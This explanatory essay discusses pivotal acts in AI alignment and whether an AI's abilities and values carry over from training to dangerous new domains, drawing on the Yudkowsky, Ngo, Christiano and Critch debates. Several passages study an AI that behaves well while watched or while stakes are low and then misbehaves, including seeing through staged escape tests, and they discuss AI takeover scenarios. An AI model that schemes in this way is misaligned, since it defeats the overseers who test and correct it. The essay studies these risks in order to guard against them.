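# Does what an AI learns in training carry over to new domains, and could it be trusted to design a pivotal act?

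## What is a pivotal act, and why would an AI be asked to design one?

A pivotal act is a single action that would take the world out of danger from advanced AI, or at least greatly improve the odds of escape. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), popularized it. He argues that nobody knows how to perform such an act, so anyone who hopes to perform one will have to get the design from an AI that is better than any human at the engineering involved.

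Such an AI could not have practised on real pivotal acts. Its makers would have trained it on cheaper and safer tasks, and they would be betting that both its abilities and its good behaviour carry over to designing a pivotal act.

### Training, ability and values

A neural network might control a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse. The network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a camera picture as a list of brightness values, multiplies and adds through layer after layer, and outputs wheel speeds. At first the weights are random, so the robot drives into the shelves.

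The usual cure is gradient descent. Engineers record what a human driver did in front of each picture and define a loss, one number for how far the network's wheel speeds lie from the driver's. Calculus supplies a slope for every weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Each weight then takes a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

A weight of 0.50 with a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.48. After millions of such updates, the robot drives well. Its engineers chose the examples and the loss, but they did not write the procedure that steers the robot and cannot easily work it out from the weights.

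Reinforcement learning needs no human driver. The robot tries things and earns a reward, such as one point for every parcel that reaches the loading bay, and training adjusts the weights to make the choices that led to reward more likely. The robot can find routes that no driver would have thought of, which makes reinforcement learning attractive wherever people can recognise a good result but cannot produce one themselves.

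Suppose the engineers trained the robot in three warehouses, all with dry concrete floors and in daylight. Those situations, and how often each occurred, are its training distribution. Generalisation is how well the robot performs in situations it did not meet in training. A fourth, similar warehouse is a mild test of generalisation. The wet deck of a ship at night is so different from the warehouses that researchers would call it "out of distribution".

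Suppose the loading bay had a yellow door in all three warehouses, and somebody then moves the robot to a building where the yellow door belongs to a broom cupboard. If the robot crashes into a pillar, its capability has failed to carry over. If it avoids every pillar but stacks the parcels in the cupboard, its capability is intact and the problem is in its trained values, meaning the goals, preferences and restraints that training gave it, as they show in what it does with its abilities. In training, taking parcels to the bay and taking them to the yellow door earned the same reward. The mistake hardly matters with parcels, because somebody will soon notice it and retrain the robot, but a pivotal act leaves no chance to correct it.

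### What counts as pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. (Arbital was an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on alignment.) An existential catastrophe makes a large negative difference over the same span. "Pivotal" originally covered both, so an AI wiping out humanity also counted as a pivotal event. This left researchers without a precise word for the good events alone, even though how hard it is to bring those about is a separate question from how hard it is to cause a catastrophe. By late 2021 they had narrowed the term to good events that secure a win or drastically raise its probability.

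Arbital's definition of a pivotal act is deliberately strict, because a long enough chain of reasoning can connect almost any work to the fate of the world. One of its examples is a grant-seeker who wants to write about robotic cars and unemployed truck drivers. Unemployment could slow economic growth, which could worsen relations between countries and make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step may be true, but the paper is only one small input among many. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market don't qualify either.

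A card game makes the idea more precise. A dealer draws from a deck with a few aces, which represent superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability. Red aces are good for humanity and black aces are fatal. The dealer keeps drawing until an ace or another card ends the game. A card that changes the aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, because it doesn't fundamentally change the game. The game doesn't define exactly where the line falls between these two cases, and Arbital lists some borderline ones, including a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies.

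People on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, sometimes use "pivotal act" for anything that would delay dangerous AI by a few years. But a contributor there pointed out that a delay qualifies only if it comes with a way to use the time to reach a good outcome. A six-year delay is enough if somebody has a plan that works in six years, but otherwise the delay has to last as long as the work takes.

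### Why the design would have to come from an AI

In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this in a long written conversation. Ngo, an AI researcher, was the more hopeful of the two. Near the start, Yudkowsky explained why he thought somebody must perform a pivotal act. His reasons concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with a human breadth of ability, and are roughly as follows.

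1. AGI becomes possible, and then possible to scale up to dangerously superhuman levels.
2. In the best case there follows a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors have it, and those few can choose not to scale it that far.
3. Others catch up. Too many people then hold code that would destroy the world if someone turned up its intelligence, and sooner or later someone does.
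4. Somebody therefore has to use the period of grace to do a thing that prevents this.
5. Nobody knows of such a thing within unaided human reach. If anyone did, people could go and do it today.
6. So the first holders of AGI must do it with the AGI, having aligned the system well enough that it carries out the act without killing everybody.

Much of the argument depends on the fifth step, which Yudkowsky bases on having looked for an act that people could perform by themselves and not found one. The second and third steps are forecasts about how quickly AI improves and spreads. Someone who expects AI to spread more slowly, or defenders to keep pace, need not accept the sixth step.

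Yudkowsky's stock example is building self-replicating nanomachines that operate in the open air and using them to melt all GPUs, the chips on which companies train large AI systems. He told Ngo that this was an illustration and that he did not plan to do it. It shows how powerful an act would need to be and how far such an act lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that respectable people will discuss. It would be a poor plan even by his own standards, since machines loose in the open world would have to get a great many details right. He said he had a different act in mind that would be easier to align, but he did not name it because it too lies outside the window.

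Much would be simpler if an AI too limited to be dangerous could carry out or design a pivotal act. In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky denies that any such "weak" pivotal act exists. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, reprints the passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) and agrees with it. Burning all GPUs would stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later, but having a language model post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would not. The passage argues that any AI strong enough to keep every other AGI from coming into existence is too strong for weakness to make it safe.

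The same difficulty defeats attempts to pick a safe subject for the AI to work on. Arbital's example is a sealed-off program that outputs only machine-checkable proofs of theorems chosen in advance. It might well be safe, but no one knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if anybody found one, he would drop other lines of research to pursue it. He also made the point about plans in general. A program that prints an instruction to save the world is harmless but useless. People would already have any plan that was both sufficient and easy to find, so they would want an AI for the part that is hard to think of. This is why training is a worry, since the AI has to be good at something its makers could neither do themselves nor let it practice.

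### Gentler candidates

Melting GPUs is the most violent of the proposed acts. Arbital describes a less destructive one, in which an AI can build molecular machinery but its makers have barred it from modelling human minds in detail. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them in software, then use the device to run copies of fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. At that rate a century of thought takes less than four days. This would not save the world by itself, since the fifty might still fail to solve alignment, but they would have almost unlimited time to check their work instead of having to rush. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, has a variant in which thousands of fast copies monitor AGI projects around the world and step in locally before anything dangerous happens, without mass destruction of property.

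Emulation requires less force than the nanomachines do, but hardly less invention. An AI would still have to design a scanner that nobody can build today, and do it without simulating whole human brains as test cases.

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo proposed two candidates that rely on politics instead. The first is to monitor all potential AGI projects closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either suspecting the other of racing in secret. The second is to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that are compelling enough to scare key decision-makers into holding progress back. Yudkowsky rejected both. He argued that any politically possible level of monitoring would be too weak to help once the know-how had spread. He also asked why people shouldn't start monitoring now, if the AI would contribute so little to it. He equated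 compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he considers just about the worst thing to try to align.

That last reply moves too fast. A demonstration can persuade because it is true and the audience can check it. Somebody who shows a minister a working cyberweapon has manipulated no one, and the system behind the demonstration need not understand ministers at all. Yudkowsky's objection fits an AI that picks its words for their effect on the listener, which is only one way to read Ngo's proposal. On monitoring he stands on firmer ground, at least for 2021, though his is a judgement about governments and has nothing to do with how AI works. (Ngo had opened with another candidate, faster progress on alignment research itself, which raises difficulties of its own.)

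### The quarrel over the framing

Ngo agreed to argue within these terms but said that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default". The remark is understandable, because the framing starts from a world that ends unless somebody does something decisive, so any less decisive proposal counts as a failure by definition.

Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) deals with one kind of pivotal act, in which an AGI developer forcibly shuts down every other AGI project, whether by hacking, tiny robots that wreck hardware, mass media campaigns or threats. Critch argues that the intention does harm long before the act. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate an adversarial stance toward the rest of the world. Neighbouring institutions stop trusting it, its own staff begin to distrust one another, and if it ever holds a powerful technology it will feel pressure to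 act before competitors can defend themselves. Competitors who hear of the plan have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, and so to race harder.

Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he also argues that this does not mean the first successful developer should be the one to stop them. He thinks that well before AGI, a company is likely to have surprising capabilities it can show to neutral, influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. He agrees that humanity should develop tools to disable a runaway AI's hardware in an emergency, but objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build these tools.

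Several readers of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* thought that it wrongly treated pessimism as a fallacy. One wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts picture a world in which most organisations do not worry about AGI, and that it is no use telling them the job belongs to the United Nations if they cannot persuade the United Nations to care. Another, arguing from the opposite side, asked why a safe first AGI would have to shut anybody down. Unless attack is overwhelmingly easier than defence, it might instead deploy vaccines, deter attackers and help rivals strike bargains. Neither comment settles the disagreement, which is about how institutions respond to evidence and about the balance of attack and defence.

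Critch's second post proposes replacing the pivotal act with a pivotal process, in which many actors bring about a pivotal outcome, a change that would make the world safe, with no single institution responsible for the whole. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a far more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part. He thinks the process would be safer, because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier, because it causes less alarm.

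Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He said he had talked of burning GPUs to be frank that such things are scary, and that a vague proposal sounds milder only because it is vague. Another reader added that a system able to recognise rogue AI would have to be large, complicated and constantly updated, so a rogue AI could probably hack it. Both points weaken Critch's example, but he had already declined to defend it as sufficient. Neither point addresses his claim that a plan for unilateral force makes everyone more desperate years before anyone carries it out. Even if many parties shared the work, some person or AI would still have to invent the monitor.

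Bensinger replied to Critch that nobody should rule out either route. He welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to stigmatizing pivotal acts. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that such an act will prove necessary should want people to have thought about it calmly beforehand. He also distinguished two meanings of "safer", since a cautious procedure may be less likely to cause a disaster but more likely to be followed by one. His example was the early months of COVID-19, when American regulators held back tests that might have done some harm, and the lack of testing did much more harm. Likewise, extra steps and actors slow down the most careful AI project while careless ones continue.

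Another objection, from a critic on LessWrong, is that the concept of a pivotal act creates an artificial break in the range of possible actions and nudges people towards heroics. Safety in complex systems mostly doesn't come from heroics. A nuclear power plant is safe because engineers intervene at many points and add layers of defence to stop failures from spreading. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but no one would base a safety policy on that. On this view, the concept replaces a messy problem with a tidier but harder one.

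Bensinger found this too general. He argued that the rule that a single act seldom decides a complex situation tells us little about a technology with no precedent, and that anyone who relies on it will get no warning when an exception arrives. He also argued that concrete plans look harder than vague ones because their difficulties are visible. He accepts that his view contains discontinuities but says they come from the subject, because AGI is an invention and inventions go from not working to working. Bensinger estimated about a 2 to 5% chance that, if the future is saved, pivotal processes are what save it, while a critic in the same discussion gave about the same figure for pivotal acts as LessWrong usually conceives them.

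A toy calculation with invented numbers shows why each side can find the other baffling. Suppose every AGI project has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and patient work on many fronts could halve this to 5%. With three projects in the world, the total risk falls from 27% to 14%, which is a large improvement. With fifty, it falls only from 99.5% to 92%, and only something that cuts the number of projects will do much good. Yudkowsky's third step implies that the world is in the second case. His critics mostly doubt this, or think the same patient work can keep the number of projects down.

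### MIRI after 2021

MIRI now publicly advocates government action. In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky called on governments to track GPUs and prevent very large training runs. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Much of their argument is about the values an AI acquires in training. According to a critical review in Lawfare, they hold that training a mind to succeed amounts to training it to want, and that companies will struggle to steer what a superintelligence wants. *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its position, adds that human brains are far from optimal for core scientific work, while an AI can sometimes get ten times the computing power just by being connected to ten times as many GPUs.

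None of this relies on an AI-designed act, because states would enforce the halt with means they already have. This is close to the monitoring that Ngo suggested and Yudkowsky dismissed. Yudkowsky could favor a halt now without having become more hopeful about politics. He would only have to think it more likely to succeed than aligning an AGI in time, and in 2021 he already put humanity's course at well over an order of magnitude away from survival. By the standard that LessWrong contributors apply to delays, though, a halt is pivotal only if it lasts as long as alignment takes, or if somebody has a plan for using the extra years.

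## Why would the design demand ability beyond the training tasks?

An AI learns largely from its failures, and it needs a great many of them. That is fine when it is steering a simulated robot, but it is a serious problem when it is building a machine out of molecules, because each failure could take a laboratory months of work. The problem is worse when a failure could kill people.

Yudkowsky argues for this in three items of *AGI Ruin*, his numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. Item 10 is that engineers normally let a system act, score the result and adjust the weights, but they can't do this with actions that would kill them if they went wrong. Whatever makes the AI behave well therefore has to come from training in safe conditions and still hold in dangerous ones. Item 11 is that a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive, so the AI's cognitive machinery,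 meaning the internal procedures it uses to solve problems, must work far beyond the tasks it was trained on. Nor could anyone make a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. Item 12 is that a much more capable system has options a weaker one lacks, so new problems may appear, and old ones that a patch seemed to have fixed may return.

Put together, the items give an argument in five steps:

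1. A pivotal act needs competence in a field where real trials are expensive, slow or dangerous.
2. Training takes a great many trials, so the AI must get that competence from cheaper and safer tasks.
3. If the competence does not carry over from those tasks, the AI cannot produce the design.
4. If it does carry over, the AI is working where it could do great harm, and nobody has been able to train or test its values there.
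5. Its values must therefore carry over too, or nobody can trust the design.

A short formula shows how the two halves fit together:

chance of a trustworthy design = chance that ability carries over × chance that values carry over, given that ability did

If the chances are 80% and 25% (both invented), the combined chance is 20%. Even if the AI were certain to succeed at unfamiliar science, the combined chance would rise only to 25%. Good results on hard problems raise the first number but may not raise the second.

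Someone can accept all five steps and still think the second number is large. Yudkowsky thinks it is very small, for separate reasons. He doesn't require the AGI to have perfect values. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept one that did the engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

### What a million trials would cost

The price of each trial strongly affects whether it is practical to train an AI by trial and error. Suppose an AI needs a million attempts to learn a skill. In a simulator, at $1 of computing time per attempt, the training would cost $1 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. If each attempt instead meant building a device in a laboratory, at $1 million and one month apiece, the training would cost $1 trillion. It would also take over 83,000 years if every attempt had to wait for the result of the last. A thousand laboratories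 working in parallel would cut this to 83 years but would still spend $1 trillion.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If the AI needed only a hundred, they would cost $100 million and take a little over eight years, or ten months with ten laboratories. Governments pay for larger projects than that. So the argument holds only if the trials, besides being expensive, are also needed in large numbers or are so dangerous that even one failure is too many.

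### Three gaps between training and use

"Out of distribution" covers several kinds of change, and an AI can handle one but not the others. For example, the makers of an AI that learned to design enzymes in a simulator might now want it to design a molecular machine.

The subject is new to the AI, and what makes a good enzyme may not make a good motor. The makers can test for this gap fairly easily by setting problems from fields left out of the training and checking whether the answers work.

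The AI may also need more ability than it had when its makers last examined it closely. After more training, it finds designs that no chemist would have thought of. The same ability can let it find ways to get a high score that its makers never imagined and would not want.

Finally, the stakes are higher. Once the AI is connected to a laboratory that will make whatever it orders, it has its first real opportunity to do harm. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, Yudkowsky compares this to trusting somebody with money. How a person handles ten dollars does not show whether to trust them with a billion, even if they are no cleverer than before, because a thief can work out when stealing is worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their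 book. Your colleague Bob's good behaviour as mock dictator of your town is little evidence of how he would behave as dictator of the country, because the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job.

An AI's success across one gap doesn't show that it would succeed across the others. The enzyme designer might handle twenty new subjects honestly but never have had access to a laboratory. A weak AI with full access might behave for a year because it cannot think of anything harmful that would work. A brilliant one in a sealed simulator might behave because it has nothing to gain by misbehaving. All three results are worth having, but nobody has yet seen how a brilliant AI with full access behaves, and a pivotal act would require such an AI to work in a new subject.

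Statistics gives a more exact account of what a good record is worth. If an AI passes n independent tests without a single failure, its failure rate on that kind of test is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A million clean trials put it below three in a million. This guarantee can survive a mild change of conditions. If no situation is more than k times as common in use as it was in the tests, then

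failure rate in use ≤ k × failure rate in tests

With k = 10, the limit rises to thirty in a million. But if a situation never came up in the tests, no value of k is large enough, so the formula sets no limit. Yudkowsky writes in *Irretrievability* that a difference between training and deployment voids every mathematical guarantee. That is too strong if only the frequency of familiar situations changes, but it is right about a real opportunity to do harm if the tests contained none.

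### Could a better simulator supply the trials?

A good enough simulator would turn the million-dollar trials into one-dollar ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go by simulating games against itself, and within about a day it had surpassed everything humans knew about the game. But the rules of Go are short, and AlphaZero practised with an exact copy of them, whereas a simulator of molecular machinery has to approximate nature. An AI that trains in it a million times will learn the simulator's errors along with the physics.

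Such errors can be large. Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, the first full-scale American test of a thermonuclear bomb, in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had treated lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, as almost inert. A simulator built on that assumption would have given the wrong answer on every run, and only the real explosion revealed the mistake.

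Knowing the physics is not always enough either. Yudkowsky's example is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could put a probe in a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth.

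These examples are all failures, and *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for never mentioning the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. The complaint is partly fair, since engineers do sometimes get a new machine right the first time. Yudkowsky explains that they choose projects that should work according to well-understood science, then spend years ruling out surprises. If he is right, a simulator will help most with the designs closest to existing knowledge, which are the least likely to need an AI. The exception would be an act that needed only software or a proof, such as a theorem that would save the world, though nobody has found one. Trials would then be easy to run, and the argument's first step would fail.

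### AlphaFold and other specialised systems

Another option would be to combine several specialised AIs instead of building a general one. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shape of a protein, is the obvious precedent. Some of Yudkowsky's critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve that problem. AlphaFold, a narrow program, then made great progress on it without any of the broad abilities that worry him.

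In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that designing nanotechnology would require equations or other abstract concepts that nobody has today, and that AlphaFold would do only a very small part of the work. Yudkowsky added that AlphaFold has no machinery for inventing such concepts or using them.

Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but expected people to get more and more out of narrow systems. If they had too few simulations, for example, they could train another narrow system to help with that. Yudkowsky replied that this plan is circular, because a civilisation with too few samples to train its AI for a task also has too few to train a second AI to generate the missing ones.

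This is right when the missing samples can only come from the expensive experiments, but often they can come from somewhere else. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out for other reasons, and AlphaZero needed only the rules of Go. Chemists can calculate the forces within small groups of atoms, which takes a lot of computation, and train a network on the results to estimate the forces in larger groups. The larger groups are outside the network's training distribution, so somebody still has to check its estimates against real experiments. But the network can only be wrong about forces. It doesn't choose what to build, so there is little reason to worry about its values, which is an advantage of dividing the work.

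The remaining reason is the need to invent new concepts. Ngo suggested that people built early engines without needing deep principles, and Yudkowsky answered that steam engines did not work until engineers had the mathematics of heat. Ngo was closer to the truth about the history, since Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before thermodynamics. But this helps his case less than it might seem to, because people could tinker with those engines for decades to improve them. Engineers can do without theory if they can run many trials, which a pivotal act doesn't allow.

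### A few real trials, and people to fill the gaps

An AI might also learn from far fewer than a million trials. Later in 2021, in a conversation with Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center and one of his main opponents in these debates, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames. That is still a large number if each trial takes a month in a laboratory, but the theoretical minimum is much lower. A yes-or-no result can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty perfectly chosen experiments could pick one design out of a million, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that an AI much smarter than people could learn from less evidence than people need.

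However, choosing those twenty experiments would take extraordinary skill, and the AI would need to have learned that skill in earlier training. Its makers would have reduced the number of dangerous trials by using a more capable AI. That makes it easier to start work in the new subject, but it widens the gap between this AI and the weaker ones they could study safely.

People can do some of the work as well. Ngo argued in 2021 that humans will always do whatever AIs cannot yet do. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano describes how AI systems might train on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large collaborations that involve many humans at first and fewer over time. He thinks nobody plans to build the kind of AI criticised in item 11, which practises safe tasks millions of times and then goes straight on to nanotechnology.

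Christiano's picture is closer to how engineering works. Engineers don't need a million failed airliners to learn to build one, and a team that wants a molecular machine can test a bearing before it tests a motor. But the project still depends on its hardest step. Yudkowsky told Ngo that science consists of some shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, and that it doesn't work if any of them is missing. If there is even one step that neither humans nor limited AIs can do, the project needs a more capable AI for it, and the argument applies to that AI. Nobody knows how many such steps a pivotal design contains, because nobody has produced one.

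### Can the makers close the gaps gradually?

Christiano also rejects the drastic shift in item 12. He argues that no foreseeable way of building AI involves training a system at a low level of intelligence and then using it at a high one, because companies keep training as the intelligence rises. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects the views of eight researchers at the company. One mostly disagreed with item 12 on similar grounds. Another objected to item 10, asking why anyone should count on good behaviour carrying over to dangerous conditions when they could train the AI for what they want in those conditions.

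The size of the steps will depend partly on how fast AI progresses. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* judged that Christiano's predictions have done better than Yudkowsky's, though not by a huge margin, and reported that Christiano now sees only a 40% chance of a slow transition to very powerful AI, by his own definition of slow. Faster progress leaves less time to examine each new system before the next one arrives.

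The makers can train an AI in dangerous conditions up to a point. They can give it a real laboratory but only tiny quantities of material, or stage a fake opportunity to escape and train the AI not to take it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *A Closer Look at Before and After* that an AI dumb enough to fall for the fake is not the one that matters. They add that being told you have a weapon is noticeably different from having built one yourself and understanding how it works.

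Small steps work well against incompetence. A treasurer who cannot add will get the accounts wrong at $10, so the employer will find out while little money is at risk. But one who plans to steal once the safe holds a million dollars will keep perfect accounts until then, however slowly the sum grows. Gradual training can therefore help a lot with new subjects and rising ability. It helps much less with higher stakes if the AI calculates when to misbehave, and the five steps do not establish whether training produces such AIs.

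Correcting mistakes as you go also requires that you remain able to correct them. In November 1982, NASA engineers sent new battery software to Viking 1, a lander that had been working on Mars for six years. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact. Yudkowsky tells the story as an example of a mistake that disabled the engineers' plan for handling mistakes.

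Yudkowsky and Christiano are closer on this than their tone suggests. Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, when a failure of alignment cannot be undone. He denies that people can learn nothing from experiments before it, and Yudkowsky calls that a misreading of his position. A commenter on *Irretrievability* concluded that the real disagreement must be about how much of what people learn from weaker AIs will still hold for the one that matters, and that this cannot be estimated from lost space probes.

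## Why expect skill at one kind of task to bring skill at another?

An AI that could design a pivotal act would have to be good at something it had never practised. In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated where such an ability would come from and what other abilities would come with it. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to invent nanotechnology would, for much the same reasons, be close to being able to take over the world, even if no one had trained it for that. Ngo thought training could leave out much of what a takeover would require.

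In a preface to the published conversations, Yudkowsky asks readers to report what he said on each occasion and not to call any of it his main idea. He chooses arguments to address the other person's doubts, so a point he discusses for an hour may not be central to his view.

### Deep and shallow patterns

Two pupils can get full marks in a test on the seven times table, one by memorising the answers and the other by knowing how to add sevens. The second pupil can also work out 7 × 143.

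Yudkowsky would call the memorised answers shallow patterns and the adding a deep one. An AI can store a huge number of narrow regularities, or it can have procedures that it reuses on many kinds of problem. On 5 September he described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, very unlike what natural selection built in humans.

One way to tell the two apart is to give a system an example slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Predicting the result is harder. Yudkowsky said he would have liked to predict that GPT-3's successor might know 27 × 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. But he had already learned from Codex, a related model that writes computer code, that these two skills are closely related.

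Shallow systems can still be powerful. Yudkowsky allowed that such a system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach if it memorised enough proof patterns and searched hard enough. In a later conversation with Ngo about scientific reasoning, he could not absolutely rule out that an AI could be a good scientist by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but it would surprise him. He thinks inventing nanotechnology requires throwing away the generalisations behind your earlier answers, finding new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask.

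The distinction is hard to apply in advance. When an AI does something that seemed to need deep thought, either the AI may have become deeper or the task may have been shallower than it looked. Yudkowsky took GPT-3 as some evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and some evidence that its task needed less depth than he had thought. Go had also turned out to be shallower than many people thought, while shallow methods could not handle the last 0.1% of driving conditions. Telling the two explanations apart requires testing the AI on problems further from its training or finding out how it solves problems.

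### Red cars and blue cars

Suppose engineers train a network to drive red cars and never show it a blue one. It will almost certainly drive blue cars too, because steering and braking don't depend on the paint. Yudkowsky used this example on 5 September to explain why he distrusts plans for an AI that can do one thing but not another. Engineers might get the network to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability. Three days later he added that a network that can't drive blue cars is possible in principle, but that he doesn't expect gradient descent to find that one first.

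Ngo asked why training should favour such general systems over others that score equally well. Yudkowsky answered that hard problems contain many subproblems, and that overlapping procedures are an easy way to solve them all. He expects many kinds of search to find these procedures before finding a separate solution to each subproblem.

An AI that learns nothing general from easy tasks might still learn a general procedure from hard ones. Suppose a separate trick for each subproblem takes 1 unit of training, while a general procedure takes 50 units to learn and 0.2 units to adapt to each subproblem. A task with 10 subproblems then takes 10 units with tricks and 52 with the general procedure. A task with 1,000 takes 1,000 units with tricks and only 250 with the general procedure. But gradient descent moves in small steps that reduce error, so it will reach the general procedure only if half-formed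 versions of it already help, even when that procedure would take less training overall.

The example of the cars also assumes the thing in dispute. Everyone knows that colour has no bearing on driving, but it is far from obvious that designing molecules and manipulating people differ only in the paint. Yudkowsky's reason for thinking they overlap is consequentialist planning, which means searching for actions whose predicted outcomes score highly by some standard:

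chosen action = the action whose predicted outcome has the highest score

Planning an experiment and planning a swindle both involve searching for a set-up that meets a goal. A chemist wants one that will give different results depending on which hypothesis is true, while a swindler wants one that will make the victim hand over money. Much of the search can stay the same when the goal changes. The swindler also needs to know a lot about people, which a chemist may not, but an AI that learned from human writing would already have plenty of that knowledge.

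Ngo replied that influence on the world comes in degrees, and that a good scientist needs much less of it than a chief executive. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the machinery needed to produce it. He argued that asking for one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would be asking for nearly as much as asking for a hundred million.

Each of them also thought ignorance was misleading the other. Yudkowsky argued that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will think them more separate than they are. In the later conversation he compared them to somebody who sees the two hands of a watch moving at different speeds and doesn't know that one battery drives both. Ngo said that ignorance can also make people lump abilities together because humans happen to have them all. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that somebody who had never heard of the visual and auditory cortex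 might assume that any mind able to see could also hear. So ignorance about how minds work doesn't favour either side.

### What evolution selected for

On 8 September, Ngo suggested asking how much extra reward an AI engineer would get from modelling people, compared with getting better at engineering. If it would get very little, training would put little pressure on it to become a manipulator. Yudkowsky replied that humans did not gain each ability by being rewarded for it. Running nuclear power plants did not help our ancestors have more children. Selection favoured genes that helped them chip handaxes and scheme against rivals, and those genes also built brains that could design reactors.

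He sketched how this might have happened. Sexual selection for neatly chipped handaxes, or something like it, raised intelligence a little. Past a certain point, outwitting other members of the group became a great advantage, and doing so required a model of how they thought. Our ancestors could then use the same ability to model their own thinking, which made them reflective and contributed greatly to their general intelligence. All this time they lived on the same savannah, and evolution selected for the same thing, reproductive success.

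So selection for a few practical skills can produce a general mind, but that doesn't mean it usually does. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that beavers have specialised abilities for building dams and show no sign of learning to build bridges. He also noted that no animal has evolved to smelt iron for its claws. He takes this as a sign that narrow learning doesn't achieve very much. It also means that in almost every species, selection for specialised skills has produced only specialised skills.

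Ngo argued that AI training lacks much of what made humans generally capable and hungry for power. Our ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete with one another, while a network might spend its training on mathematics. Humans also inherited almost no knowledge, because of what he called the genomic bottleneck. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possibilities, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to specify each of the roughly 100 trillion connections in an adult brain. Genes therefore can't carry what parents have learned, and every child has to learn about the world again.

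On Ngo's account, this made people better at unfamiliar tasks and also more "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large aims and the ability to pursue them for a long time. Engineers can copy a network's weights, so each new copy starts with everything the original had learned. Training therefore puts less pressure on networks to be good at learning from scratch.

Yudkowsky agreed that the bottleneck is one reason humans generalise. He granted that a theorem-prover trained without anything like it would plausibly take longer to become able to take over the world, but said that every profitable or world-saving task he could think of looked more dangerous than proving theorems. The bottleneck may also be looser than Ngo assumed. Most of the genome seems to do nothing, so it had room to encode more knowledge if that had been useful.

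In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo also attributed part of the human leap to a sudden growth of culture. AI systems learn from human culture from the beginning, so he doesn't expect them to get the same boost. Yudkowsky answered that AI would have advantages brains lack, since people might run more and more of it.

Ngo thought specialised training could also do a lot. He argued that evolution could have produced someone who would beat the mathematician John von Neumann at football by selecting for footballing instincts, and he saw no reason why the same approach should fail for science. Yudkowsky doubted that people would reach nanotechnology through specialised instincts alone before they built a deep, general AI.

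### Abilities that training might leave out

Ngo imagined an AI that has learned to do experiments lasting a few hours or days. It reasons very well over that time, but after a week or a month it forgets what it was doing, because training never rewarded a longer memory. He thought something similar could happen with self-modelling. An AI might be an excellent scientist but hardly know that it is an AI or that people are training it.

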